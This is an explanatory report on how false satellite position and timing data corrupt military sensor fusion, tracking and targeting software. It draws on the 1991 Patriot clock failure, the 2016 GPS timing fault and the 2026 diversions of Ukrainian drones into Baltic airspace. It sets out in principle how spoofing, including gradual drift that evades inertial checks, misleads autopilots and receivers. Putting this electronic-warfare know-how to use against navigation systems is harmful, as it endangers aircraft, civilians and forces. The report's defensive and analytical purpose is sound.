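# False position and time data as a single point of failure for military AI decision models

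## How position and time data reach a military decision model

Positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) means knowing where one is, how to get elsewhere, and what time it is. Armed forces get most of their PNT data from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), whose satellites broadcast timed radio signals to receivers. The United States runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), Russia GLONASS, Europe Galileo and China BeiDou. *Defense Navigation Capabilities* (2021), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how American forces use the data to find their location and orientation, plan routes, and combine intelligence and surveillance reports from different sources.

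Software processes much of this data before a person sees it, and some of it never reaches a person. A decision model is software, learned or rule-based, that turns data into a ranking, a recommendation or an action. Examples include an autopilot that steers a drone towards its next waypoint and a program that ranks possible targets. Such a model can work as designed and still give a wrong answer if it receives a false position or clock reading.

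### How a receiver finds position and time

When GAO wrote, GPS had 31 satellites orbiting about 20,200 kilometres up. Each carries an atomic clock and transmits a repeating code that the receiver also holds in memory. The receiver shifts its copy until it matches the incoming code. The size of the shift is the signal's travel time, which is multiplied by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. In an example from UNAVCO's *Decoding the GPS Signal*, a shift of 70 milliseconds means a distance of roughly 21,000 kilometres.

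Three such distances would fix a point in space if the receiver's clock were perfect, but it is far from perfect. Atomic clocks cost too much for ordinary receivers, which use small quartz oscillators like those in a wristwatch, according to the European Space Agency's *What about errors?*. If the satellite and receiver clocks differ by one microsecond, a millionth of a second, the range is wrong by 299.79 metres, according to Penn State's *GPS Ranging*.

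The receiver gets round this by treating its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i* it measures a "pseudorange", a distance that still contains the clock error:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

Here x is the receiver's position (three numbers), sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. That makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Solving the equations gives both position and time, which is why a cheap GPS receiver also works as an excellent clock. Betz (2019), in *Achieving Robust and Resilient Navigation and Timing for Defense Applications*, puts GPS accuracy at a few metres in position and tens of nanoseconds in time. Betz wrote for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

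The formula also shows how a false answer can arise. Adding one microsecond to every delay leaves the computed position unchanged but makes the clock wrong by one microsecond. If only one satellite's delay is increased, the computed position moves by an amount that depends on where the satellites are in the sky. Anyone who controls the delays therefore controls both position and time. The receiver reads the satellites' positions sᵢ from a data message that they broadcast along with the code, rather than measuring them itself.

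According to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026), satellite navigation signals are typically well below the receiver's own thermal noise when they reach the ground. The receiver can detect them only because it knows the code in advance, and a modest transmitter nearby easily drowns them out.

Civil signals can be imitated because their format is public. It is published so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, but the same documents describe what a counterfeit has to look like. Clausnitzer (2024), in *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that public signals carry neither encryption nor authentication, and that most devices "blindly" trust whatever they receive. Since July 2025, however, Galileo has put a cryptographic signature on the data in its open signal, which helps receivers that check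 it. Military signals are encrypted, and nobody can generate a valid one without the key.

### Jamming, spoofing and meaconing

Jamming overwhelms satellite signals with noise, so a receiver gets no position or time. Spoofing uses counterfeit satellite signals to make a receiver report a false position or time. According to the pilots' handbook quoted in FAA's *GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the effects of spoofing can begin at once or after a delay, and can last after the counterfeit signals stop.

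Meaconing is the rebroadcasting of real navigation signals. A receiver that locks on to them computes the position of the antenna that first picked them up, and a time that is behind the true time by the length of the relay delay. Signing or encrypting the signals does not by itself reveal the rebroadcast, because the signals are genuine.

A false fix can occur without an attacker. Argo and colleagues recount that someone at a navigation conference in Portland in 2017 did not shut down a signal simulator properly, and many smartphones within about ten metres locked on to it and showed the wrong date or time.

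A wrong position or time is usually worse for downstream software than none. Betz writes of receivers in general that erroneous outputs "can be more troubling than mere denial of service". The clearest explanation comes from civil aviation, where OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, gathered 950 participants to study GPS spoofing. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) separates an "unavailable" receiver from a "contaminated" one. When a receiver is unavailable, the crew loses some functions and flies on with inertial navigation and radio beacons, which have long been accurate enough for the en-route part of a flight. A contaminated receiver keeps supplying coordinates, altitude, date and time, all of which may be false.

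A programmer can write a rule for a missing value, such as switching to another sensor, slowing down, turning back or asking the operator. A false value that is in the right format and within the plausible range doesn't trigger that rule. Receivers also check whether their signals are consistent, and civil aviation has developed this check into a method of bounding error. But engineers designed the traditional version to catch one faulty satellite, so counterfeit signals can pass it if they all agree with one another.

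A receiver does not always recover when it leaves the spoofed area. False orbital data can stay in its memory until they expire, possibly hours later, while the position looks normal in the meantime. OPSGROUP shows the track of United flight 83 from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024. The aircraft encountered spoofing early in the flight, and its track jumped about for the rest of the journey. The workgroup suggests, only as a plausible explanation, that the receiver was mixing valid and invalid measurements.

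### One position report, step by step

Suppose a reconnaissance drone sees a parked vehicle while counterfeit signals make the drone calculate its position as 400 metres too far east. The distance is invented, but this is the usual way for false position data to reach a decision model.

The drone's receiver computes position, velocity and time from the signals it picks up. It is designed to treat any signal with the structure of a satellite signal as genuine, and the orbital data in the message as true. It usually also estimates the error in its position. If counterfeit signals are strong and consistent with one another, that estimate can be small even though the position is wrong.

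The drone's navigation system then combines this position with data from its other sensors, especially the inertial ones, which calculate position from measured acceleration and rotation. This process, called sensor fusion, weights each sensor by how much the designers trust it, commonly with a Kalman filter. The navigation system accepts the receiver's estimate of its own error without checking it, so a false position with a small error estimate gets a heavy weight.

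GPS data also go to vehicle systems that have little to do with steering. In airliners, OPSGROUP found that false GPS data affected the clock, the weather radar, the data link, the terrain warning system and the emergency locator beacon. Clausnitzer warns that an aircraft may offer no way to identify or deselect an erroneous signal.

The next stage is the track, a system's running record of where one object is and how it moves. The drone's camera measures the parked vehicle's position relative to the drone, say 1,200 metres due north. Software adds that to the drone's own position to get a map coordinate. The coordinate is 400 metres out even though the camera's measurement is correct, because any error in the observer's position carries over in full to whatever it observes. The tracking software assumes that the observer's position is correct.

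Tracking a moving object also depends on knowing when each observation was made. The position error equals the object's speed multiplied by the error in the time stamp, so a lorry moving at 20 metres per second is misplaced by 100 metres if the stamp is five seconds wrong. Timing errors inside the receiver have a much larger effect, because a radio wave travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. A time error too small to matter to a track can therefore ruin a position fix. A large error in the date can leave the position correct but corrupt every record that carries the stamp.

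The track then goes out over a network and joins others in a shared picture, on the assumption that all contributors use the same map and the same clock. The network typically carries a coordinate, a time and perhaps an uncertainty, but not the raw signal measurements in which an expert might have noticed the counterfeit. Civil air traffic control has a similar problem because aircraft broadcast their GPS position to controllers. OPSGROUP lists a wrong position on the controller's screen among the risks.

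The decision model treats the coordinate as correct and uses it to calculate which unit is nearest, whether friendly troops are too close, and whether a protected building lies within a forbidden distance. Suppose a rule forbids recommending a strike within 300 metres of a school, and the vehicle is 100 metres east of one. If false position data puts the vehicle 500 metres from the school, the check passes even though the rule itself is sound.

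The chain ends with a person or a weapon. The person sees an icon on a map and has no reason to doubt it unless an independent source contradicts it. A weapon given false coordinates will fly very accurately to the wrong place if its own receiver works and it is outside the area of the counterfeit signals. GAO warns that falsified data could lead units to move or fire in a direction they did not intend.

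### Three kinds of decision model

The damage a false position does depends on where the software runs. Onboard autonomy steers a vehicle or weapon directly and acts within fractions of a second, often with no operator watching. A drone given a false position therefore corrects an error that does not exist and leaves its intended course almost at once. The harm may be limited to that one machine if it shares no data with others.

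Track-building software determines which reports concern the same object. If one observer's position is wrong, the software can record a single lorry seen by two drones as two lorries, or merge two vehicles some distance apart into one. These errors are harder to undo than a shifted coordinate because the software then assigns later reports to the wrong object.

Systems that recommend plans or targets, such as the Maven Smart System used by American commands, work from the output of tracking software and seldom process satellite signals directly. They are slower, and a person normally reviews their recommendations, which gives some chance of catching the error. But one recommendation can move many units, and by then the false coordinate has passed through several processing steps and looks like established fact.

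In all these cases, the false data reach the model while it is in use. Corrupted training data are a separate problem, in which errors introduced deliberately or by accident into the examples a model learned from make it go wrong even on correct inputs. Restoring the GPS signal does not fix such a model; engineers have to find the bad examples and train it again. When only the input is false, the model itself is sound, and correct data restore correct answers, except where bad tracks remain in the record. False input becomes corrupted training data if a force records its sensor data during spoofing and later trains a model on those recordings.

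### Common-mode error and the single point of failure

Averaging readings from several units reduces independent errors but not errors the units share. If ten drones make independent errors with a typical size σ, the average of their readings has a typical error of σ/√10, about a third as large. A common-mode error affects many units or sensors at once because they share a source. If all ten drones share an error b, averaging does not reduce it, and the agreement between their readings looks like confirmation that the readings are correct.

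In cruder spoofing, a transmitter imitates a single location and gives every receiver in range roughly the same false position. A shared picture would then show a dozen vehicles on one spot, which somebody might notice. OPSGROUP has also recorded false positions that move in circles, form complex patterns or imitate realistic paths, which are less conspicuous. False time is harder to spot by comparing receivers, since their clocks are supposed to agree.

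A single point of failure is related to a common-mode error, and the two are often confused. Evans (2018), in *The problem with GPS in the modern military*, defines a single point of failure as one crucial element whose loss can incapacitate the rest of the system, and reports that a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had applied the term to GPS. Because this definition concerns loss, a force can be well prepared for losing GPS and still have no defence against a common-mode error, which can go undetected and so never trigger the backup.

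Betz argues at greatest length that GPS is a single point of failure for the American armed forces. According to Betz, no one ever decided that they should depend on it. Dependence grew as thousands of separate programmes each found that GPS made their own system cheaper or better, with no overall strategy and little oversight. Betz quotes General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that "almost every weapon we drop is a GPS guided weapon". A task force of the House Armed Services Committee concluded more cautiously in 2020 that GPS could be a single point of failure for the US military, and GAO repeated this in 2021.

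The Defense Science Board's *Position, Navigation, and Timing Control* (2024), written by outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, calls GPS the "gold standard" and predicts that in any major conflict the United States will face the kind of jamming seen in Syria and Ukraine. It also notes that even fixed command centres, which have little need for GPS positioning, rely on GPS for time.

Hardly anyone denies the dependence on GPS, but some argue that existing safeguards already keep a GPS failure from becoming a general one. Betz, who opposes this view, presents some of the arguments for it as three "myths" to answer: that the current modernisation of GPS will soon supply everything needed, that most systems could manage with maps, compasses, data links and the like, and that technologies to replace GPS are about to arrive. Betz concedes some truth to each. Dyer (2026) supports the view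 more directly in *Summary of Testimony of Lisa Dyer*, telling a House subcommittee that a robust commercial industry in complementary PNT already exists and serves American users. Her testimony may reflect her position as director of the GPS Innovation Alliance, an industry group.

Inertial navigation is the strongest of the safeguards because it needs no outside signal, which leaves almost nothing to jam or counterfeit. Betz wants to make inertial sensors and precise clocks the core of military receivers, with GPS used only to correct them. But inertial position estimates drift. A constant error *a* in measured acceleration grows into a position error of ½at² after time *t*, so an error of one millimetre per second squared becomes 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten. Better instruments drift more slowly, but according to the Defense Science Board, none holds high precision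 indefinitely, however expensive it is. They need periodic correction, which in most systems comes from GPS. A short-range missile may never need correcting, but a drone on a long patrol will, and a false GPS signal would then introduce errors into its inertial system.

Encrypted signals counter spoofing more directly. In 2022, GAO described the Pentagon's programme as combining a stronger encrypted signal, M-code, with anti-jam antennas. But M-code protects only users who have receivers for it, and in 2024 GAO found that delays to ground and user equipment still prevented widespread use, nineteen years after the first capable satellite was launched. Encryption also does not stop jamming. OPSGROUP describes one state that jams an encrypted military signal so that receivers fall back on the civil one, then spoofs the civil signal. This can work only if the receiver's designers allowed the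 fallback.

The remaining safeguard is the people who use the data. GAO notes that training, tactics and procedures could overcome some threats to GPS. A navigator who looks out of the window and sees a river in the wrong place, for example, has made a check that no transmitter can interfere with. But an operator watching a screen whose map, icons and clock all draw on GPS has nothing independent to look at. Clausnitzer also describes repeated false terrain warnings that pilots cannot mute and that gradually lead them to pay less attention. Betz adds that crews seldom meet realistic interference in exercises, so they may not recognize it.

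The Pentagon's stated plan is to layer its sources of position and time data. GPS World's *DoD PNT Task Force Charter* (2020) describes GPS covering the globe, ground-based transmitters covering regions, and inertial sensors and clocks on each platform. Accounts of the plan's progress differ. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups, found "only marginal progress in many areas" in a GAO assessment published on 7 October 2026. RNTF's page on the assessment, *GAO Dings DOD on PNT Leadership... Again* (2026), also carries a trade-press summary that instead reports milestones reached and schedules adjusted. The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, which ask the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each to consider merging their scattered efforts. Two months after the assessment, the Inside GNSS+ column *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) still argued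 that the department needs a backup on American soil and that providing one is part of its mission.

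## Clock errors: the Patriot failure of 1991 and the GPS timing fault of 2016

A military system can get the time wrong without enemy interference. In 1991 a rounding error kept an American air-defence battery from tracking an incoming missile, and in 2016 the US Air Force loaded bad timing data onto half of its GPS satellites. Engineers traced both faults to particular numbers in software.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

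On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 99, according to the U.S. Army's *Petroleum and Water Department honors fallen from 1991 missile attack*. A battery of Patriots, ground-based interceptor missiles directed by radar, was protecting the nearby air base but did not engage the Scud. The General Accounting Office (GAO) report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributed the failure to how the battery's computer handled its internal clock; GPS was not involved.

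After the Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks. It ignores everything outside a zone around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud. The prediction depends on the target's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in that time shifts the gate by the target's speed multiplied by the error, just as a wrong time stamp shifts a track.

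The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, starting when the crew switched the system on. To turn the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, just as one third never ends in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. In Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). That is too small by about 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth counted. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

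100 hours = 360,000 seconds = 3,600,000 tenths

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

GAO gives a clock error of 0.3433 seconds and says that this shifted the range gate by 687 metres. But the same report gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would produce a shift of about 575 metres. A shift of 687 metres requires a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, which the other distances in GAO's table also imply.

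Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift reached the limit after about 20 hours and was five times the limit after 100 hours.

Skeel noticed that rounding alone could not explain this. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the absolute time, and if the software rounds both times the same way, nearly all of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a microsecond, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

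Skeel later found that programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock count when they modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed the new conversion, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The clock error had been harmless while both times shared it, but the computer now subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full third of a second went into the prediction.

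The Army knew of the problem two weeks before the attack. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft, and Army officials assumed no one was running it for much longer. The officials received the Israeli measurements on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the barracks was hit.

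The clock error put the range gate in the wrong place, so the battery could not try to intercept the Scud. Even a correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The retirement of satellite SVN-23

GPS keeps its own time scale, which has run without interruption since January 1980. Most of the world's clocks follow Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), to which timekeepers occasionally add a leap second. The satellites therefore broadcast a few numbers that receivers use to convert GPS time into UTC. In January 2016 the difference was 17 seconds, plus a correction of a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

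On 25 January 2016 the Air Force retired SVN-23, the oldest satellite in the GPS constellation. *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* (Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues, 2016) reprints the Air Force's official statement, which attributed the timing fault to a ground software error that appeared when the satellite was removed. The fullest technical account is *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues. Fifteen satellites broadcast a false correction at some point between 23:26 UTC on 25 January and 13:11 the next day, a span of 13 hours and 45 minutes.

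Leaving out the whole leap seconds, a receiver computes the correction as

correction = A₀ + A₁ × (present time − reference time)

In the false data, A₀ was −13.7 microseconds, but it is normally a few nanoseconds at most. The reference time was 11 May 2014, about 625 days in the past, when it should have been about three days in the future. Over 625 days, the rate A₁ added 0.7 microseconds, bringing the total to −13.0 microseconds. Receivers that left out the A₁ term were wrong by 13.7 microseconds, so both figures appear in accounts of the fault.

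Positions stayed correct because a receiver does not use UTC to find them. It solves for its position and clock error in GPS time, which was never wrong, and converts to UTC afterwards. In iTnews' *Satellite failure caused global GPS timing anomaly*, a physicist multiplied 13 microseconds by the speed of light and wrongly warned of navigation errors of just under four kilometres. That calculation would apply if the measured travel times of the signals had been off by 13 microseconds, but they were accurate.

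The fault hit equipment that takes UTC from GPS. *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) reports many thousands of affected clocks. The fault disrupted the BBC's digital radio because neighbouring transmitters, which have to send the same stream in step, began to interfere with one another. *GPS Anomaly Event*, by Chronos Technology, a British company that looks after timing equipment, describes telephone and transport networks whose synchronisation units rejected the GPS input and switched to their own oscillators. Units with a good atomic clock or a second source of time suffered no harm. Chronos logged the last events early on 28 January, a day and a half after the satellites were back to normal.

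The Air Force had received no reports of trouble with GPS-aided munitions, as one would expect, because a guided bomb needs position and GPS time rather than UTC.

### What armed forces need shared time for

Defense One's *Time Warfare* (2017) lists sensing, sensor fusion, data links, secure communications and electronic warfare among the military activities that depend on precise time. The precision they require varies greatly.

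Many military radios jump between frequencies in a pattern that looks random to an outsider, which makes them hard to jam or overhear. Sender and receiver must jump together, so they need the same time of day. The US Army's SINCGARS radios need to agree only to within four seconds, according to *Sync Time*, a page of the operator's manual. An error of 13 microseconds is about 300,000 times smaller than that. Link 16, a data network that Western aircraft and ships use to exchange tracks, can run without an outside time source. According to the defence magazine ADBR, one terminal defines the network's time and the others adopt it, although some terminals take their time from timing pulses derived from satellite signals.

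Encrypted and spread-spectrum signals need clocks to agree more closely. The receiver has to match its own copy of a secret code to the incoming signal, as a GPS receiver does. It uses its clock to estimate roughly where to start, so a poor clock makes the search longer and can make it fail. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Precision Time and Time Interval Science and Technology* (2002) describes a guided bomb that may have less than a minute to lock on to GPS under jamming. It assumes that the receiver's time must be accurate to within 100 microseconds, a limit that an ordinary receiver clock exceeds after drifting for 100 seconds. The 13-microsecond GPS error of 2016 would fall within that limit. When the clocks are too far apart, the receiver usually loses the signal, and users notice that quickly.

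Clock errors also matter when forces combine radar reports, because a wrong time stamp misplaces a moving target. In the US Navy's cooperative engagement system, one ship can fire at an aircraft that other ships are tracking, and missile-defence radars pass predicted flight paths to interceptors. The 2016 error of 13 microseconds would hardly matter here, because a Scud moves only about two centimetres in that time. The Patriot's error of a third of a second would misplace the missile by more than half a kilometre. Safran, which makes timing equipment, writes in *Encrypted GPS M-Code* that the US Army's air-defence network needs end-to-end delays of less than one millisecond.

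The most demanding use is finding a transmitter from the times at which its signal reaches several receivers. Armed forces use it against radios and radars, and Montminy (2007), a US Air Force captain, studied it as a way to find the devices that set off roadside bombs. The principle is GPS in reverse. If receivers A and B pick up the same signal at times t_A and t_B, then

d_A − d_B = c × (t_A − t_B)

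where d_A and d_B are their distances from the transmitter and c is the speed of light. All the points that satisfy this equation lie on a curve, a hyperbola. A third receiver gives a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. According to ITU's *Comparison of time-difference-of-arrival and angle-of-arrival methods of signal geolocation* (2018), from the UN agency for telecommunications, GPS can keep receivers synchronised to better than 20 nanoseconds, which corresponds to about six metres.

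Now suppose that receiver A stamps every arrival 13 microseconds late. The difference in distance is then wrong by

299,792,458 m/s × 0.000013 s ≈ 3,900 m

How far this moves the transmitter's computed position depends on the geometry. If A and B are 20 kilometres apart and the transmitter is halfway between them, the computed point moves about 1.95 kilometres towards B, because every metre closer to B is also a metre further from A. If the transmitter is 50 kilometres out to the side, level with the midpoint, the curve passes about 10 kilometres away from it. With only three receivers on flat ground, the two curves will usually still cross at one point, so the system reports a single, precise and false location. A fourth receiver would help reveal the error, since the curves would no longer all meet at one point.

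If all the receivers were wrong by the same 13 microseconds, the error would cancel in the subtraction and the location would be correct. But Mujunen and colleagues at the Metsähovi radio observatory in Finland found that in 2016 different receiver models on the same site went wrong at different times. A location system that took UTC from such a mixture would have been vulnerable to this error, while one that used GPS time directly would not.

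### When clocks agree and are wrong

This cancelling makes timing faults hard to detect, because comparing two clocks shows only whether they differ. *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST* (Lombardi, 2016) describes this problem at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps civil time in the United States and routinely compares distant clocks through GPS. During the 2016 fault, a comparison showed an error if only one of the two receivers had accepted the false data, but looked normal if both had. Only about ten of the roughly 80 timing receivers that NIST could check were unaffected, so comparisons would often have been between two receivers that were both wrong.

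Comparing GPS with an independent clock doesn't show which one is wrong if the software always treats GPS as correct. Metsähovi has hydrogen masers, which are extremely stable atomic clocks, and a program that compared one of them with GPS every hour. When the two differed by 13 microseconds, the program issued a warning that the maser had failed, because its programmers had assumed that GPS would always be right. The program also monitored only one of the four GPS receivers, so it missed the first jump, which happened in another. The observatory has since extended the check to all four.

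Chronos found that switches in one transport network had rejected the signal from about 30 percent of its timing units, though the units themselves showed no visible alarm. Air Force operators learned of the fault from users and, by the official timeline, confirmed it at 07:49 UTC, more than eight hours after the first false broadcast. The published standard for civil GPS allows at most a one in 100,000 chance in any hour of a UTC error above 120 nanoseconds without a timely alert. The 2016 error was over a hundred times larger than that threshold, though Kovach and colleagues argue that the standard was still met for receivers that followed the rules on dates.

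The Patriot differed because its software held two conflicting versions of the time, and comparing them could have exposed the fault. But a healthy system also shows an empty range gate when no missile is coming, so the computer could discard the Scud's echo as irrelevant and carry on normally.

A clock error is much less dangerous when the people responsible know about it. In December 2025 a power cut in Colorado put official US time out by 4.8 microseconds. The RNT Foundation's *NIST Loses Time* (2025) reports that NIST could measure the lost time and correct for it. IFLScience's *Time Is Not Broken* reports that NIST arranged to contact affected users. The foundation adds that for many systems, internal agreement matters more than true UTC. That is reasonable for a radio network, but a system that passes its results to others also needs a way to check whether its time is right.

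In 2016 receivers could catch the fault by checking the date of the UTC corrections. A set of corrections is normally valid for six days, and the faulty data dated from May 2014, so some receivers rejected it. Every user also had at least one satellite in view with correct data. Kovach and colleagues propose that receivers choose the most recent set with a plausible date, but they acknowledge that this gives no protection when the date is plausible and the correction itself is wrong. Data from another fault could have a plausible date, and an enemy who counterfeits the data has every reason to give it one.

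## Air: Ukrainian drones diverted into NATO airspace

In 2026, Ukrainian attack drones bound for Russian ports and refineries entered the airspace of Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland, all members of NATO. Countries around the Baltic Sea believe an enemy caused the drones' navigation errors on purpose, unlike the clock faults of 1991 and 2016, which were accidents. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, reports Lithuania's explanation that Russia broadcasts false GPS signals to steer the drones off course. Russia denies interfering with GPS.

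If Lithuania is right, only the drones received a false position. Once radar had found a drone, the radar operators, pilots and ministers who had to respond generally knew where it was but not why it was there.

### The incursions of 2026

On 23 March a drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later others came down in Latvia and on the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause. Two more drones came down in Finland on 29 March, and Ukraine apologised.

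The incidents became more serious on 7 May, when three drones flew into Latvia from Russia. Two crashed and one left, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). Firefighters found four damaged tanks, all empty, at an oil depot in Rēzekne. The town is nearly 50 kilometres from the border, and nobody had stopped the drones on the way. In the political crisis that followed, Latvia's defence minister resigned on 10 May and the prime minister three days later, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

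On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. Livingstone calls this the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day an alert in Vilnius closed the airport and sent residents to shelters. Government leaders went to a bunker beneath parliament, which PBS's *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets* describes as a first for a NATO capital since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

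The flights continued into the winter. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 to 11 November, and that one of the warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Jets scrambled again over Latvia and Estonia on 27 November. In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Defence Minister Martin Herem gave the latest count for Estonia as 39 drones on 12 days, with six of the drones falling on Estonian territory.

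### The evidence for Russian spoofing

Ukraine and its neighbours agree that the drones were Ukrainian, that Ukraine had not meant them to enter NATO airspace, and that Russia was interfering heavily with satellite navigation in the region. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) mentions both spoofing and jamming at the time of the shoot-down. But none of the official statements gives the positions that a drone's receiver computed in flight. Those positions would be the most direct evidence of whether spoofing, jamming or a planning mistake had sent the drone astray.

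Governments differ in how confidently they attribute the diversions to Russia. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says investigations "proved" that Russia deliberately diverted the drones, according to Ukrinform's *Drone incidents in Latvia caused by Russian EW, Ukraine’s FM Sybiha says*. Ukraine has a reason to prefer that explanation, since its own drones did the damage. In the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026), the Latvian armed forces write that a drone brought down on 14 August had entered from Belarus "most likely" under the influence of Russian electronic warfare. Estonia is more cautious. Herem lists electronic interference, the effects of Russian air-defence fire, and human or technical errors in setting the route as possible causes. He has no confirmed explanation for a drone that reached Estonia through Lithuania and Latvia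 on 11 November.

It is also unlikely that Russia can steer these drones at will, because so few crossed into Estonia. Herem said that thousands of drones had attacked targets near Estonia in the same period, so the 39 that crossed the border are probably less than two percent of the total. The diversions look more like a side effect of interference meant to protect the ports, though some could have been deliberate.

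Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, says in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) that Russia had three spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, in early 2025 and now has 36. He puts their reach at up to 450 kilometres but does not explain how it was measured. Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity expert, told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that the estimate was "quite realistic". He added that hills, buildings and forests weaken the signals near the ground but do not shield aircraft.

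The curve of the Earth matters even more than hills. Signals at GPS frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, and a standard approximation for the greatest distance *d* they cover, in kilometres, is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitter and the receiver in metres. If the antenna stands 30 metres high, a reach of 450 kilometres requires a receiver at about 10,700 metres, where airliners cruise. A drone at 1,000 metres is within reach only up to about 150 kilometres away, and a drone at 100 metres only up to about 64.

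The Kaliningrad antennas could therefore have misled the drone that crashed in southern Lithuania, 100 to 150 kilometres away, if it was flying high enough. They are a poor explanation for drones that went astray near Ust-Luga, a Russian port about 600 kilometres from Kaliningrad that Ukraine frequently targets. Spoofing there would need transmitters on the Russian mainland. Reuters does not connect the 36 antennas with any particular drone, although many later accounts do.

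A transmitter in orbit would largely escape this limit because it has a direct line to a large part of a continent. Small Wars Journal's *The Silent Dependency* (2026) refers to investigations that traced GPS interference over Europe to a source in space. The interference affected an aircraft carrying European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in 2025. The article names no satellite and gives no measurements. The incident is also a doubtful example, because flight-tracking data published soon afterwards showed the aircraft reporting good GPS reception throughout. Interference from orbit would still be a serious development if researchers confirm it, because hills and antennas that ignore signals from near the horizon would give little protection.

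### How an autopilot goes astray

An autopilot steers until its computed position matches the next waypoint. If the computed position is wrong by an amount *e*, then

computed position = true position + e

and the drone arrives at the waypoint minus *e*. Suppose that false signals place a drone 60 kilometres too far east. It will fly to a point 60 kilometres west of its target while its own navigation data show it exactly where it should be. For a drone flying north through Russia towards the Gulf of Finland, an error to the west can mean Latvia or Estonia.

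Experts describe two ways this could happen. In BB.lv's *Experts explained how Russia redirects Ukrainian drones towards the Baltic states* (2026), the drone loses the real signals, searches for new ones and accepts a stronger counterfeit. It then computes a position deeper inside Russia than its real one and turns west to correct the error. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* describes false timing signals that change the drone's path gradually, so that the autopilot never registers a deviation. Navigation software could notice a sudden jump in position by comparing GPS with inertial sensors, but a gradual change is much harder to catch.

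Jamming can also send a drone across a border without giving it a false position, and from the ground this looks the same as spoofing. A drone that has lost GPS and flies on with a heading error of five degrees will be about 44 kilometres off course after 500 kilometres.

The drones that hit Rēzekne may also have mistaken Latvian oil tanks for Russian ones. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, pointed out that both drones hit the same point. In European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he suggests that onboard software was searching for the kind of target it had been programmed to find, and that the Latvian tanks looked like those in Russia. Nobody has confirmed this. If Kairišs is right, the image-recognition software received a correct picture and correctly recognized an oil tank, but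 it was safe to use only if the navigation system had already brought the drone to the right country.

Iran described a more ambitious deception of an autopilot in December 2011, after its forces captured an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone, near the city of Kashmar. The Iranian government said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that the unit had jammed the control links, which made the drone fall back on its autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS data so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

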